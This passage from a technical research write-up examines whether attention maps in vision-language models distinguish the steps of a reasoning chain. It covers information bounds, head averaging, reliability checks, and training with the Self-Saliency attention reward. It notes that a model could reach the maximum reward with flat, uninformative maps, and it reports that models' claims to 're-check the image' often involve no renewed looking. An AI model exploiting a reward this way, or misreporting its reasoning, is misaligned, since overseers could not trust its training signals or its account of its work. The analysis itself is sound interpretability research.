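The term $h(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The last term is the maximum uncertainty that can remain about the true step when the guess is wrong. With eight candidates and 25% accuracy, $\varepsilon$ is 0.75 and the minimum is $3-0.811-2.106$, or about 0.08 bits.

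Textbooks often give a simpler version of Fano's inequality. The version in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) replaces the binary entropy $h(\varepsilon)$ with its largest possible value, one bit, and $K-1$ with $K$. For the café score, this gives a minimum of −0.25 bits, which rules nothing out.

An observer that is right 25% of the time can have more information than the exact minimum. Karim and colleagues show that the information equals 0.08 bits only if the observer's guesses are all equally reliable and its errors fall evenly on the wrong candidates. An observer that can tell arithmetic maps from the rest, but knows nothing else, correctly identifies on average one of the two arithmetic maps and one of the other six. Its accuracy is also 2/8, but it always knows which of the two groups a map belongs to, which gives it 0.81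 bits, about ten times the minimum.

Zheng and Benjamini warn that the Fano bound may be "a vast underestimate" and propose an estimate for measurements with many roughly independent components. Their formula gives about 0.22 bits for 25% accuracy with eight candidates. But it assumes that the experimenter draws the candidates at random, which doesn't describe steps that follow one another in a chain and return to the same sign very well.

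A low score from one observer does not limit how much information the maps carry about the step. If 25% were the Bayes accuracy, an inequality listed by Sason and Verdú would leave at least 2 bits of uncertainty, so the maps could carry at most 1 of the 3 bits. But a fixed rule or a small classifier may score far below the Bayes accuracy, so a 25% score from either would not establish that limit.

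Karim and colleagues give an example of how much information an observer can miss by looking only at a model's answers or at a middle layer, though they studied text and internal states instead of attention maps. They gave the small language model Qwen2.5-3B a prompt that assigned words to keys, followed by filler text, and asked for one of the words. In one setting, the model's top-rated word out of about 50 candidates was correct only 25.5% of the time. By Fano's inequality, this implies that the model's answers carried at least 0.45 nats (about 0.65 bits) of information about the correct word. On the trials where the model gave a wrong candidate, a linear classifier recovered the correct word from the final layer 73.9% of the time, while the same kind of classifier recovered it from a middle layer only 8.3% of the time.

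### What averaging over heads can lose

By the data-processing inequality, averaging the maps of several heads can lose information about the step but cannot add any. If $M_1,\dots,M_n$ are the maps of the separate heads, $M$ is their average and $\hat S$ is the observer's guess, then

$$I(S;\hat S)\;\le\;I(S;M)\;\le\;I(S;M_1,\dots,M_n)$$

with the photograph and the candidate sentences held fixed. *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) uses the first half of this chain, the fact that a guess never carries more information than the observation behind it. The second half holds for the same reason, because anyone who has the separate maps can compute their average.

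In an extreme case, averaging over heads removes all information about which step produced the map. Suppose one head marks the sign during the sign step and the tray during the tray step, and another does the reverse. Either head's map would be enough to identify the step, but their average would be the same for both steps.

The evidence on how much real models lose is mixed. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) shows example maps from two tests in which a model has to find the object that a phrase describes. The average over all heads concentrated on the right object, as did the average over the 20 heads that the paper identifies as responsible for locating visual information. The average over the remaining heads largely missed the object. In these examples, the 20 heads contributed enough attention to dominate the full average. However, the paper shows only a selection of maps, and each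 is for one phrase rather than for several steps on the same image.

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) did study reasoning steps, and their measurements show a larger loss. They divided each image into regions, blocked the model's access to them, and recorded how much the log-probability of a step fell. Then they tried to predict these effects from the step's attention to each region. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an average over all layers and heads had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, while a sum with one learned weight per head reached 0.72. Random scores reached 0.31, where one would expect something near zero, so the absolute values call for caution. But both predictors used the same attention weights and differed only in how they combined the heads. The task was to find the regions that matter to a step, so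 the result does not show how much identification accuracy would improve.

The inequality does not rank averages over different sets of heads. Berger and colleagues selected two heads from layer 22, but neither the average over those two heads nor the average over the whole layer determines the other. After their training, attention to the named regions in a fixed set of texts rose in the whole-layer average but not in the two-head average.

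A real observer may also do better after averaging. A classifier that receives a thousand separate maps per step has many more inputs but no more chains to learn from, so it may fit noise that averaging would smooth out. Deleting attention sinks can help the overlap rule in the same way, even though it discards data. If accuracy rises after either change, it is because the observer uses the information better, not because the maps contain more of it.

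### Whether a step's map agrees with itself

An observer may also fail because the maps are unstable. A researcher can check for this with split-half reliability, a method from psychological testing. Rerunning the model on the same text would not reveal instability, since it produces the same attention weights. For the split-half check, the researcher divides each step's tokens into two halves and computes a map from each half, then compares a step's first-half map with the second-half maps of all $K$ steps and picks the most similar. Chance is again $1/K$, and the check requires neither boxes nor the meaning of the sentences.

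Reporting only how similar the two halves of a step are would be misleading because of the shared component. In the four VLMs that Berger and colleagues analysed, the patch with the most attention was always in a corner of the image, and it received 2.3 to 7.8 times as much as an average patch. Halves of different steps might therefore have a correlation of 0.9, just as two halves of the same step might. Matching shows whether the two halves of a step resemble each other more than they resemble halves of other steps.

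Splitting the tokens into odd and even halves can inflate the result, because every token then has a direct neighbour in the opposite half. Neighbouring tokens have almost the same preceding text and position, so their attention may be similar whatever the sentence is about. A slow drift of attention across the image during the chain could be enough to match the halves perfectly.

Cutting each step in the middle and leaving out a few tokens on either side of the cut reduces this problem. But the two halves may then refer to different things, as in "A plate holds one slice of cake", where the plate is in the first half and the cake in the second. The researcher also needs to control for the remaining nearness, and can do so by comparing the second half of each step with the first half of the next, leaving out the same number of tokens between them. These halves are as close in the text as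 the halves of a single step, so if their attention maps are just as similar, the apparent reliability comes from nearness. Comparing a step with a paraphrase of it would avoid neighbouring tokens altogether, but would change the words.

Half-maps are noisier than full maps because they average over fewer tokens, so a mediocre result may understate how stable the full maps are, especially for short steps.

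### Reading accuracy and reliability together

Suppose the half-maps match well, nearness doesn't explain the match, and the overlap rule scores close to the region oracle. Then the maps are stable and differ as the sentences' regions predict, provided the controls for position, length and similar cues hold up.

Maps can also be reliable when the overlap score is near chance. The steps then have recognisably different maps, but the differences do not follow the regions the steps name. A trained classifier may still be able to match maps to steps, as when the map for the cyclist step always highlights the same empty pavement. If the classifier fails too, the maps may differ in ways peculiar to each chain, and only someone with access to the model could match them.

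If neither check beats chance, the averaging may be hiding a signal. A clear signal at the word "plate" can disappear in a mean over nine tokens, so the researcher should repeat the test with the nouns alone before concluding that the model's attention does not distinguish the steps. A signal concentrated in one word may also explain why some maps fail the split-half check but still allow some identification, since only one half of the sentence contains that word.

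An observer can also score above the region oracle. In a single chain, this may be luck. Without the arithmetic steps, an observer who matches perfect maps to the café sentences one to one, and guesses among the three sign steps, will get all six right one time in six. Over hundreds of chains, luck is an unlikely explanation. The researcher may have drawn the regions too coarsely, since the three sign steps refer to different lines on the sign. If the maps marked these lines, there would be six distinct regions and the oracle would be 100%. The observer may also be using cues unrelated to place. To test this, the researcher can score the observer only on steps that share a region, where guessing among the three sign steps gives 33%, and check whether the observer still beats 33% on a grey image.

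## Does the map change when the question changes?

The simplest identification test uses one image and two texts, such as a question about the bicycle in a photograph and another about the dog. If the map stays the same when the question changes, it is unlikely to distinguish the sentences of a reasoning chain. Two recent papers make similar comparisons, and their results appear to conflict. *AnswerMap* reports that the centre of a model's attention map barely moves when the query changes. Vu and colleagues found that changing the question alters which part of the image gets the most attention almost as much as changing the image does.

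### Attention that misses the object

*AnswerMap* proposes a heatmap built from the model's answers instead of its attention weights. The method divides the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model one row or column at a time, and asks whether the queried object is in it. Each cell's value is the probability of a "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of a "yes" for its column. Raw attention is one of the baselines.

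The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-4B a description of something in a photograph, had the model output the coordinates of a point on it, and looked up each map's value at that point. One score is how many standard deviations this value is above the map's mean, so chance is 0. The other, the AUC, is the probability that the patch at that point has a higher value than a random patch, so chance is 0.5. Descriptions that single out objects came from RefCOCOg and RefCOCO+, and descriptions of anomalies came from CAVE.

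At layer 15, which the paper calls the best of the model's 36 layers, attention had AUCs of 0.380, 0.432 and 0.409 on the three datasets, compared with about 0.82 for the strip-based map. Its value at the point was about 0.2 standard deviations below the mean on each dataset. The last layer did slightly better than layer 15 on both scores in all three datasets, but its AUC never exceeded 0.49. Layer 15 had the higher correlation between the map's centre and the model's point, at 0.224 compared with −0.036 for the last layer. The researchers presumably chose layer 15 by that correlation, so some other layer might have an AUC above 0.5.

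Even at layer 15, the map's centre fell inside the described object's box on RefCOCOg 40.0% of the time, no more often than the photograph's centre did (40.5%). The paper attributes this to attention sinks. If sinks hold 85% of a map's attention and stay in place, moving the rest from the left edge to the right edge shifts the centre by only 15% of the image's width.

Sinks do not fully explain the low AUC, which depends only on how the patches rank. In a hypothetical map, a tenth of the patches are sinks and hold 88% of the attention. The other patches share the rest equally, except that the queried patch gets twice as much as each of the others. The sinks raise the mean and the standard deviation, so the queried patch is still 0.28 standard deviations below the mean. But it ranks above every patch that is not a sink, so the AUC is about 0.9. Without the doubling, the AUC would be about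 0.45. The measured 0.380 is even lower, so the object's patch tended to rank below ordinary background. One plausible cause is that attention tends to rise towards the border, while people often describe things near the middle.

The result also depends on the model. In the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, attention at the best layer was 0.33 standard deviations above the mean and had an AUC of 0.634.

The paper reports two controls, but only for its own map. On a blank image, the strip-based map was flat and scored exactly at chance. When the researchers swapped in a photograph from another example, the map followed that photograph, and its AUC at the original point was between 0.475 and 0.494. The query alone therefore gave this map no information about location. This may not be true of attention maps, since Fu and colleagues found that different prompts produce different attention maps even on a grey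 image.

None of these scores compares the attention maps for two descriptions of the same photograph. The claim that the centre barely moves when the query changes is inferred from maps of many photographs, each with its own sinks.

### Attention that moves with the question

Vu and colleagues kept the image fixed and changed the question. They tested two small open VLMs, Gemma-4-E2B and Gemma-4-E4B, and VisionQ-Judge, a version of E4B they had trained to compare images. They took the attention from the position where the model was about to answer and averaged it over all heads in a few selected layers.

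Vu and colleagues chose the layers with a method from *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues observed that a model's first layer spreads attention almost evenly over the image, while deeper layers concentrate on the regions that contain the evidence, even when the answer is wrong. Their method uses about 100 questions for which people have drawn boxes around the evidence. It ranks layers by how well their attention separates the boxed patches from the rest, and keeps the top 10%, or about four of E4B's 42 layers. On 800 other questions, the maps Vu and colleagues obtained this way had an AUC of 0.84 for all three models.

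To compare two maps, they took the quarter of the patches with the most attention in each. The overlap is the number of patches that are in both quarters, divided by the number that are in at least one. Two random quarters have a quarter of their patches in common, which is 1/16 of the image, so their expected overlap is about

$$\frac{1/16}{1/4+1/4-1/16}=\frac{1}{7}\approx 14.3\%$$

The table shows the average overlap with the map for the original question. The first three rows cover 200 photographs from GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. The other rows cover 538 questions about which image was best on a named criterion. Figures in brackets leave out the sinks.

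| What changed | Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4-E4B | VisionQ-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA: paraphrased question | 76.1% | 78.3% | 76.9% |
| GQA: different question | 28.9% | 28.7% | 26.8% |
| GQA: different image | 22.2% | 16.9% | 16.8% |
| Judging: reworded question | 88.8% (77.4%) | 80.5% (67.2%) | 78.1% (65.9%) |
| Judging: criterion of another type | 79.6% (62.3%) | 71.1% (51.0%) | 66.6% (50.0%) |
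| Judging: criterion from another question | 80.8% (64.8%) | 74.8% (56.9%) | 70.5% (56.3%) |
| Judging: different image | 61.3% (30.3%) | 42.8% (24.2%) | 30.5% (19.6%) |

On GQA, the map clearly changes with the question. An overlap of $J$ means the two quarters share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their patches, which is roughly 87% for a paraphrase, 42–45% for a different question, and 25% for random quarters. The GQA figures combine pairs of questions about the same region with pairs about different regions, so pairs about clearly separate regions would probably overlap less than the 27–29% in the table.

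### What a paraphrase is for

A paraphrase changes a question's words but not its meaning, so comparing the maps for a question and its paraphrase shows how much a map varies for reasons other than meaning. On GQA, these maps overlap by about 77%. An overlap of 77% between the maps for two texts therefore does not show that the texts differ in meaning. Only a drop below that level can help an observer identify the text, and for different questions the overlap is 47 to 50 percentage points lower.

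Whether an observer could use this gap depends on how much the overlaps vary from pair to pair. Suppose the observer has a reference map for each of two questions, made from paraphrases, and matches an unlabelled map to the reference it overlaps more. The average gap guarantees success on only about half the pairs, because a few very large gaps could produce the same average. The true figure is probably much higher, but pairs vary. For one photograph in the paper, the maps for two different questions overlapped by 47% in E2B, 14% in E4B and 10% in VisionQ-Judge. This procedure would test only reliability, as the split-half check does, because the references come from the model itself.

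The difference between two questions' attention maps may also overstate the effect of meaning. *Tinted Frames* (2026) reports that constrained framings, such as a yes/no question in place of an open one, draw attention away from the relevant region and spread it more widely. If one question is open and the other asks for a yes or no, part of the difference between their maps may come from the form of the question. A fair comparison would use questions of the same form.

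Maps changed much less when Vu and colleagues changed the judging criterion. For VisionQ-Judge, the maps overlapped by 67–71% when they changed the criterion and by 78% when they only reworded it. Across the three models, the difference between these two overlaps was 6 to 12 points.

The researchers suggest that a criterion such as sharpness applies to each whole image, so the model has to look at every option whatever the criterion is. Perfect maps would then be identical for all criteria. But the models also made little use of the criterion, much like the judges in the paper's main tests. When the researchers prevented the criterion sentence from drawing on the image, the probability of the answer fell by at most 3.7%, compared with 25–35% when they did the same to a question about a photograph. The gap between maps for different criteria may be small because the criteria share a region,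 because the models neglect the criterion, or both. In a reasoning chain, a sentence such as "The lighting looks consistent" probably behaves more like a criterion than like a question about the dog.

### How much of the map stays the same

In the maps that Vu and colleagues analysed, 10–13% of the image tokens received 86–91% of the attention under every prompt. If the same tokens receive the same shares for two questions, the two maps can differ in at most 14% of their attention.

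The overlap measure partly hides this concentration because it counts every patch in the top quarter equally, and sinks fill only about half of that quarter. When the researchers left out the sinks, overlap fell from 78–89% to 66–77% for reworded judging questions and from 67–81% to 50–65% for different criteria, widening the gap between the two to 10–16 points. The sinks had made all the maps look more alike and hidden part of the text's effect.

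These tokens may still matter to the answer. The researchers identified them only by how much attention they received, and the tokens lack the extreme internal values that Kang and colleagues found in attention sinks. Blocking them changed answers in all three models.

The 86–91% figure may not apply to every kind of question. If 10–13% of the patches were sinks that stayed in place and the rest of each map's top quarter were random, two maps would overlap by 33–41%. The measured overlap between maps for different GQA questions is only 27–29%. Unless the measured overlap leaves out the sinks, GQA maps must have fewer sinks, or their sinks must move when the question changes.

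Part of the map that stays the same when the question changes does not depend on the image either. In E2B, maps of entirely different judging images overlapped by 61%, or 30% without the sinks. Some of this overlap may come from the images all being composites with similar layouts. *R³Sieve* (2026) uses a generic prompt, as Fu and colleagues do, to estimate the part of a map that does not depend on the question. It compares division and subtraction as ways to remove that part.

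### Why the results differ

*AnswerMap* used a single layer, apparently chosen by how well the centre of its map tracked the model's own point, while Vu and colleagues averaged several layers that they had chosen using human-drawn boxes. The papers also used different models and different kinds of query. Sinks alone probably don't explain the difference in their results, since the Gemma maps separated the evidence from the rest of the image well despite their sinks.

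*Read Together, Answer Apart* measured attention in Qwen3-VL-4B, the main model in *AnswerMap*, and found that it did favour the right region. Averaged over all layers, the box around a question's target received 2.475 times as much attention as random boxes of the same size. This seems to conflict with an AUC of 0.380, but the two measures can differ. The ratio compares average amounts of attention, so a minority of questions with sharply focused maps can raise it, while the AUC ranks one patch per question and weights every question equally. Computing both measures for every layer on the same questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of layer.

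*AnswerMap* reports mixed evidence from a deletion test, which greyed out the eighth of the image with the most attention and counted how many correct answers changed. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, 18.8% changed, compared with 8.2% when a random region was greyed out. On GQA, only 3.0% changed, compared with 4.5% for a random region. A map that highlighted all the text in a photograph, whatever the question, could also produce the TextVQA result, so that result doesn't establish that attention followed the question.

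Evidence from Gemma suggests that a map can change substantially with the question if the researcher selects suitable layers and asks about particular places in the image. The map's centre is a poor measure of that change because attention sinks can keep it in place.

Reasoning chains add a complication because the preceding text can change the map even when the sentence stays the same. *Read Together, Answer Apart* measured the ratio of attention on the target box to attention on random boxes for identical questions in Gemma-4-E4B. The ratio was 2.10 when the model saw the question alone, 2.88 after unrelated questions that did not involve the image, and 3.17 after other questions about the same image. A paraphrase baseline for a reasoning step therefore has to keep all the preceding text fixed.

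## Which steps of a chain read the image

An attention map can identify its step only if the model's attention changes from one step to the next. The question stays the same throughout a chain, so any change must come from the text the model has written so far. Recent studies find that attention does change, mainly when the model is about to state something visible in the image. Later steps often draw on the text of earlier steps.

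### Shifts between regions

Some of the evidence comes from attempts to reduce the computation VLMs need. Visual token pruning discards the image tokens that seem least relevant once the model has read the question, and the model writes its whole response using the rest. *Why and When Visual Token Pruning Fails?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that this works for simple questions but not for mathematics problems with diagrams. When a common pruning method kept a third of the image tokens, Qwen3-VL-4B retained about 94% of its accuracy on three sets of simple questions, but its accuracy on MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems, fell from 61.3% to 32.2%.

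To find out why, the researchers compared the attention at each generated token with the attention at the last token of the prompt. If $a_0$ is the vector of weights on the image tokens at the end of the prompt and $a_t$ is the same vector at generated token $t$, their similarity is

$$\cos(a_0,a_t)=\frac{a_0\cdot a_t}{\|a_0\|\,\|a_t\|}$$

The similarity between two maps is 1 if they spread attention over the patches in the same proportions, whatever their totals, and 0 if no patch receives attention in both. The researchers counted a shift wherever the similarity reached a local minimum below 0.7, so that a long stretch of low similarity would not count as several shifts.

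The analysis covered 276 responses for each of two tasks. Most responses to ScienceQA, a set of simple science questions, had few shifts or none, while responses to MathVerse typically had two or more. The shifts in ScienceQA came mostly in the first 20% of the response, but in MathVerse they continued past the 60% mark. Response length does not explain the difference, because even MathVerse responses of up to 512 tokens had more shifts than ScienceQA responses of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

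Attention sinks make this count hard to interpret. Suppose one sink holds 70% of the image attention and the other 30% moves from ten patches on one object to ten patches on another. The cosine is still 0.98, so the count misses a complete change of object. In this example, the cosine would fall below 0.7 only if the sink held less than about a third of the attention. The count can also include false shifts. If the sink's share rose from 10% to 70% while the rest stayed on the same object, the cosine would be 0.46, and the step would be counted as a shift even though the object had not changed.

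An intervention experiment is evidence that many of the shifts are real. Whenever Kim and colleagues detected a shift, they briefly gave the pruned model access to newly relevant image tokens, which raised its accuracy on MathVerse from 32.2% to 52.5%. Doing this just as often at random moments raised it only to 37.7%. The model therefore seems to need other parts of the image at particular points in its reasoning.

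An identification test also depends on whether the shifts lead to different places, because the maps of two steps could both differ from the prompt's map and still be identical. Kim and colleagues compared the attention at different shifts within a response and found that it varied considerably more in MathVerse than in ScienceQA. They did not check whether each shift led to the object the sentence mentioned.

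### Why attention to the image declines

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) measured the total attention on the image in eight VLMs on four sets of reasoning problems. Averaged over all heads and layers, this attention peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the text already generated kept rising. The single highest value across all heads and layers also declined gradually.

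They then removed all the image tokens from the model's memory partway through its response. They could remove up to 59% of the prompt's tokens this way with only a very small drop in performance. The model evidently needed little direct access to the image to generate the later text, although it could still use information from the image carried by the earlier text.

The decline occurs partly because attention weights sum to 1 and the text keeps growing. If every token received equal weight, 576 image tokens would get 74% of the attention alongside 200 text tokens, but only 21% alongside 2,200. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) shows that the image's share can also fall without reasoning. Inserting about 32,000 tokens of text between the image and the question cut that share from 11.08% to 1.51% in a LLaVA model and from 5.74% to 1.38% in a Qwen2.5 model.

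Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, separated this dilution from a real loss of preference for the image. Leaving out sinks, a head's share of attention on the image is

$$m=\frac{n_{\text{img}}\,e^{\Delta}}{n_{\text{img}}\,e^{\Delta}+n_{\text{text}}}$$

where $n_{\text{img}}$ and $n_{\text{text}}$ are the numbers of image and text tokens, and $e^{\Delta}$ is the average weight of an image token relative to a text token. Dilution raises $n_{\text{text}}$ and leaves $\Delta$ unchanged. In the four heads of Qwen3.5-4B that the researchers had identified as best at locating objects, $\Delta$ fell too. Each doubling of the text reduced an image token's relative weight by about a quarter, compared with about a tenth across all the heads they studied.

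Dilution does not harm a step map, because rescaling removes the total amount of attention on the image. But the map does change when attention moves within the image, and Wang and colleagues found that the share of these heads' image attention inside the box around the evidence fell from 0.53 in the first quarter of the reasoning to 0.40 in the last. They also boosted the image scores of the four heads enough to cancel the dilution, but accuracy barely changed, from 74.1% to 74.2%, presumably because the boost did not put the attention in the right place.

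A late observation may therefore have a less specific attention map than an early one, even if it describes something just as visible. Researchers should report identification accuracy separately for early and late steps, since an overall accuracy could hide any decline.

### Words that need the image

Models often describe the image first and reason about it afterwards, so an early peak in attention to the image could be due to either the position of the words or their content. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) separated the two in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*. They gave four small VLMs a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit and solve the puzzle in a fixed form, beginning "The fruit in the image is". At each generated token, they summed the attention on the whole image, averaged it over heads and layers, and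 subtracted its mean over the dataset.

Attention to the image peaked when the model named the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it gave the numerical answer. When the researchers asked for the arithmetic first, the order of the peaks reversed. In a test with two questions about one chart, attention to the image peaked twice, once for each answer. The content being generated can evidently matter more than its position in the response, at least over short distances. The fruit responses were at most 25 tokens long, so they all fit within the early window where Sammani and Deligiannis found the peak.

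The researchers also blocked access to the image at selected words, both for the position producing the word and for the earlier text positions, which might otherwise have passed on information from the image. The table shows the percentage of fruits that each model named correctly.

| Access to the image | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
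| Not blocked | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Blocked at the introductory words | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |
| Blocked at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |

Blocking the models' access to the image at the introductory words did not lower accuracy, but blocking it at the fruit's name lowered accuracy by 27 to 50 percentage points. Some answers were still correct despite this second block because the models guessed common fruits, and the Qwen models sometimes corrected themselves a few words later.

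A step map that averages over the whole sentence includes many words that the model can predict with little help from the image. Averaging before rescaling gives these words less weight. In the fruit sentences, attention was high both at the position that predicted the name and at the next position, where the model received the name as input. Assigning a word the attention from either position should therefore capture some of the peak.

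Gupta and colleagues show when a model uses the image but not which part it uses. If two questions about a chart produce equally high peaks, their attention maps could be the same or different.

### Facts and final answers

Wang and colleagues did measure location. They call a token a fact token if it names an annotated object or states a count. Their measure compares the attention on the object's patches, $p(G)$, with the attention on an equally large area of background, $p(B)$:

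$$r=\frac{p(G)}{p(G)+p(B)}$$

Suppose the model writes "the kite is blue" and a head puts 6% of its image attention on the kite and 2% on a background area of the same size. Then $r$ is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. Uniform attention gives 0.5 whatever the size of the object. Neither the total attention on the image nor sinks outside the two areas affect $r$.

The researchers took one correct and one incorrect response by Qwen3.5-4B to each of 200 questions. They ran the model over these responses with teacher forcing and averaged $r$ over ten heads, which they had selected on other images for attending to evidence. At fact tokens, $r$ was 0.77 in the first half of the reasoning and 0.72 in the second. At the final-answer token, it was 0.50, the value for uniform attention. By then, the text contained the facts, and the model could answer from them.

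A map could score 0.50 without being flat. These heads might have concentrated on some third area, or favoured the object in some responses and the background in others. The score at the final answer was higher, at 0.59, on questions from V\* and TreeBench, two benchmarks about details in high-resolution images. There, $r$ had fallen from 0.71 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.61 in the last. For these questions, the researchers sampled positions throughout the reasoning and compared the background with all the objects relevant to the question, not just the one under discussion.

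The heads also affect the model's answers. When Wang and colleagues switched off the top four, accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 74.1% to 60.3%, while switching off four random heads in the same layers left it at 73.5%. These heads are therefore a better basis for step maps than an average over the whole model.

But a high $r$ does not show that a map is specific to its step, because heads that highlighted every object throughout the chain would also score well. An identification test needs the region of another step in place of the background. If step 1 refers to region $u_1$ and step 2 to an equally large region $u_2$, the comparison for step 1 is

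$$r_{12}=\frac{m_1(u_1)}{m_1(u_1)+m_1(u_2)}$$

where $m_1(u)$ is the share of step 1's map inside region $u$. Even this needs a correction for the shared component. Wang and colleagues already have boxes and fact tokens for many responses, so they could probably calculate it without new annotation.

Their data also suggest that visual facts make up only a small part of a chain. In the correct responses they used for training, only 13.7% of randomly sampled positions fell on visual facts. Restricting the map to nouns and counts may therefore change it considerably.

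### Sentences that claim to look again

A model's reasoning sometimes includes a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again." *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model uses the image again after such a sentence. The researchers let a model reason about one image, replaced it with a similar image that had a different correct answer, and added a sentence of this kind to the reasoning. A model that looked again should have given the answer for the new image.

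Most models did badly. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the new image, but 34.1% after the swap. The version without this training fell from 81.1% to 61.3%. When the instruction to look again came from the user in a new message, the reasoning model answered 85.4% correctly, so it could still use the image.

Attention to the image followed the same pattern. In layer 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the average score over 100 tokens rose from 2.54 before the model's own sentence to 4.98 after it. With a user's instruction, it rose from 1.80 to 6.49. The first increase is nearly a doubling, and a reader of the heatmaps might well see it, though the paper calls it negligible. It was too small to overcome what the model had already written. When the researchers doubled the attention on the image while the model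 continued its response, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%.

The swap creates a conflict between text and image that rarely occurs in normal use. It shows which of the two determines the model's output when they disagree, but a model might process the image and still produce an answer that matches its earlier text. Even so, a sentence that only introduces a look at the image has no region of its own and does not belong in the test. The next sentence can be more misleading, since "Yes, the traffic light is red" looks like an observation but may only repeat an earlier statement.

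### When the text can replace the image

Attention totals cannot show whether a sentence still depends on the image, because even a small amount of attention may be essential. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence directly in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* They blocked attention to the image from a chosen token or layer onwards, kept everything the model had already computed, and recorded how much accuracy fell.

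In their main synthetic task, Qwen2.5-VL-32B first learned which quarter of a picture contained a particular object, and then had to count the objects of a given colour in that quarter. Accuracy fell when the researchers blocked the image before the model had written the colours it needed, but there was no overall loss on the same pictures when they blocked it afterwards. They also replaced the stored image information with that from a picture with a different correct count. This moved the model's answers towards the new count when done before the model had written the colours, but had no visible effect when done afterwards.

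Text can replace the image only if it contains the right information. Supplying a list of the objects and their colours with the question removed the loss from blocking, but the same list without the colours did not. In a related experiment, a previous answer that stated the colours protected the model, but one of equal length that gave only the shapes did not.

A researcher cannot always tell from the wording alone whether a reasoning step needs the image. The researchers replayed the same 64 tokens of reasoning in two conditions, with and without access to the image while the model processed the question. Blocking the image after those tokens lowered the model's score by 6 percentage points if the question had had access, and by 14 points if it had not. Some visual information had presumably reached the model's internal states without appearing in the text.

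These experiments also help to show which layers to use. In the same 64-layer model, Osaka and colleagues found that blocking the image from layer 40 upwards harmed reasoning on a counting task about as much as blocking it in every layer, so access in the first 40 layers was of little use on its own. Other models depend on somewhat earlier layers. *What's in the Image?* (2024) reports that access in a middle band of about a quarter of the layers was enough to preserve most of a model's performance, and that models take fine details from the matching places in the image. The heads that Wang and colleagues selected were in layers 15, 19 and 23 of 32. A step map should probably come from the middle or upper middle of the network, but the researcher needs to find the exact layers for each model.

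### Choosing the steps

The main test already leaves out plans and deductions. It should also leave out promises to look again, final answers and repeated facts, so that only the first statement of each visible fact remains.

Repeated facts would make the result hard to interpret. Suppose the chain about the junction continued, "Since the light is red, she can't ride on." A phrase-grounding model would draw a box around the traffic light, and under the overlap rule the map should highlight it. But the vision-language model can take the colour from its earlier sentence, so we would learn little about its maps from an incorrect match. The repetition would also lower the region oracle.

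The researcher can check doubtful cases by blocking the image during a step and measuring how far the probability of the step's important words falls. If it hardly falls, the model did not need direct access to the image for that step. This check is better than keeping the steps with the most attention on the image, because that would select steps by the attention being tested. The researcher would be wise to also report the result for all first observations, because the steps left after this check may be the easiest to identify.

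A weak or unspecific map is acceptable for a deduction, which can still be grounded through an earlier sentence if that sentence was itself based on the image. For example, "So she has to wait" follows from the model's earlier statement that the light is red. If the model had wrongly called the light green, the map to check for the error would be the one for that observation. Rescaling may make even a weak map for the deduction look vivid in print.

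Some sentences combine both kinds of step. In "The van is closer to the crossing than the cyclist, so she can't see past it", the first half compares two positions that the chain may not have stated before, and the second half draws a conclusion from that comparison. The researcher can split such a sentence at "so" and test only the first half.

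## Training a model to attend to what each step mentions

If a model's step maps are hard to tell apart, training might make them more distinct. Self-Saliency, by Berger and colleagues, is the closest attempt so far. It rewards a VLM when its attention during a sentence falls on the objects the sentence mentions. Earlier attention rewards took their target region from the image and the question, so every step in a chain had the same target. Self-Saliency gives each step its own target, but its reward does not compare a step's map with the regions of the other steps.

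### Scoring a step

The method scores only the observations in the model's reasoning. Grounding DINO, a phrase-grounding model, draws boxes around everything an observation mentions, and together these boxes form the step's region $u_s$. The step map comes from the two heads in layer 22, which the researchers selected because their overlap scores correlated best with correct answers. If $a_s(p)$ is the step's mean attention on patch $p$, the score is

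$$\phi(s)=\frac{\frac{1}{|u_s|}\sum_{p\in u_s}a_s(p)}{\max_p a_s(p)}$$

This is the average attention inside the region divided by the highest attention on any patch in the image. The invented map below shows the percentage of image attention each patch in a 4-by-4 grid might receive during the sentence "The traffic light facing her is red." The light covers the two patches with 12% each, and the top left corner is an attention sink.

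| | Left | Centre left | Centre right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 24 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Upper middle | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Lower middle | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Bottom | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The score is 12/24, or 0.5. The same map would score 4/24, or 0.17, for a sentence about a cyclist in the two lowest patches on the left, so an observer could tell which sentence the map belongs to.

The score can also rise without extra attention on the light. If the corner fell from 24% to 12% and the 12 points it lost were spread evenly over the 13 patches outside the light, the score would double to 1. A flat map also scores 1, whatever region the sentence refers to. A model could therefore earn the highest possible reward with maps that carry no information about their step.

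### How the reward changes the model

The reward for a response is 0.4 times the average score of its observations, plus rewards for a correct answer and for the required format. The researchers train the model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The model writes eight responses to each question, and the update makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

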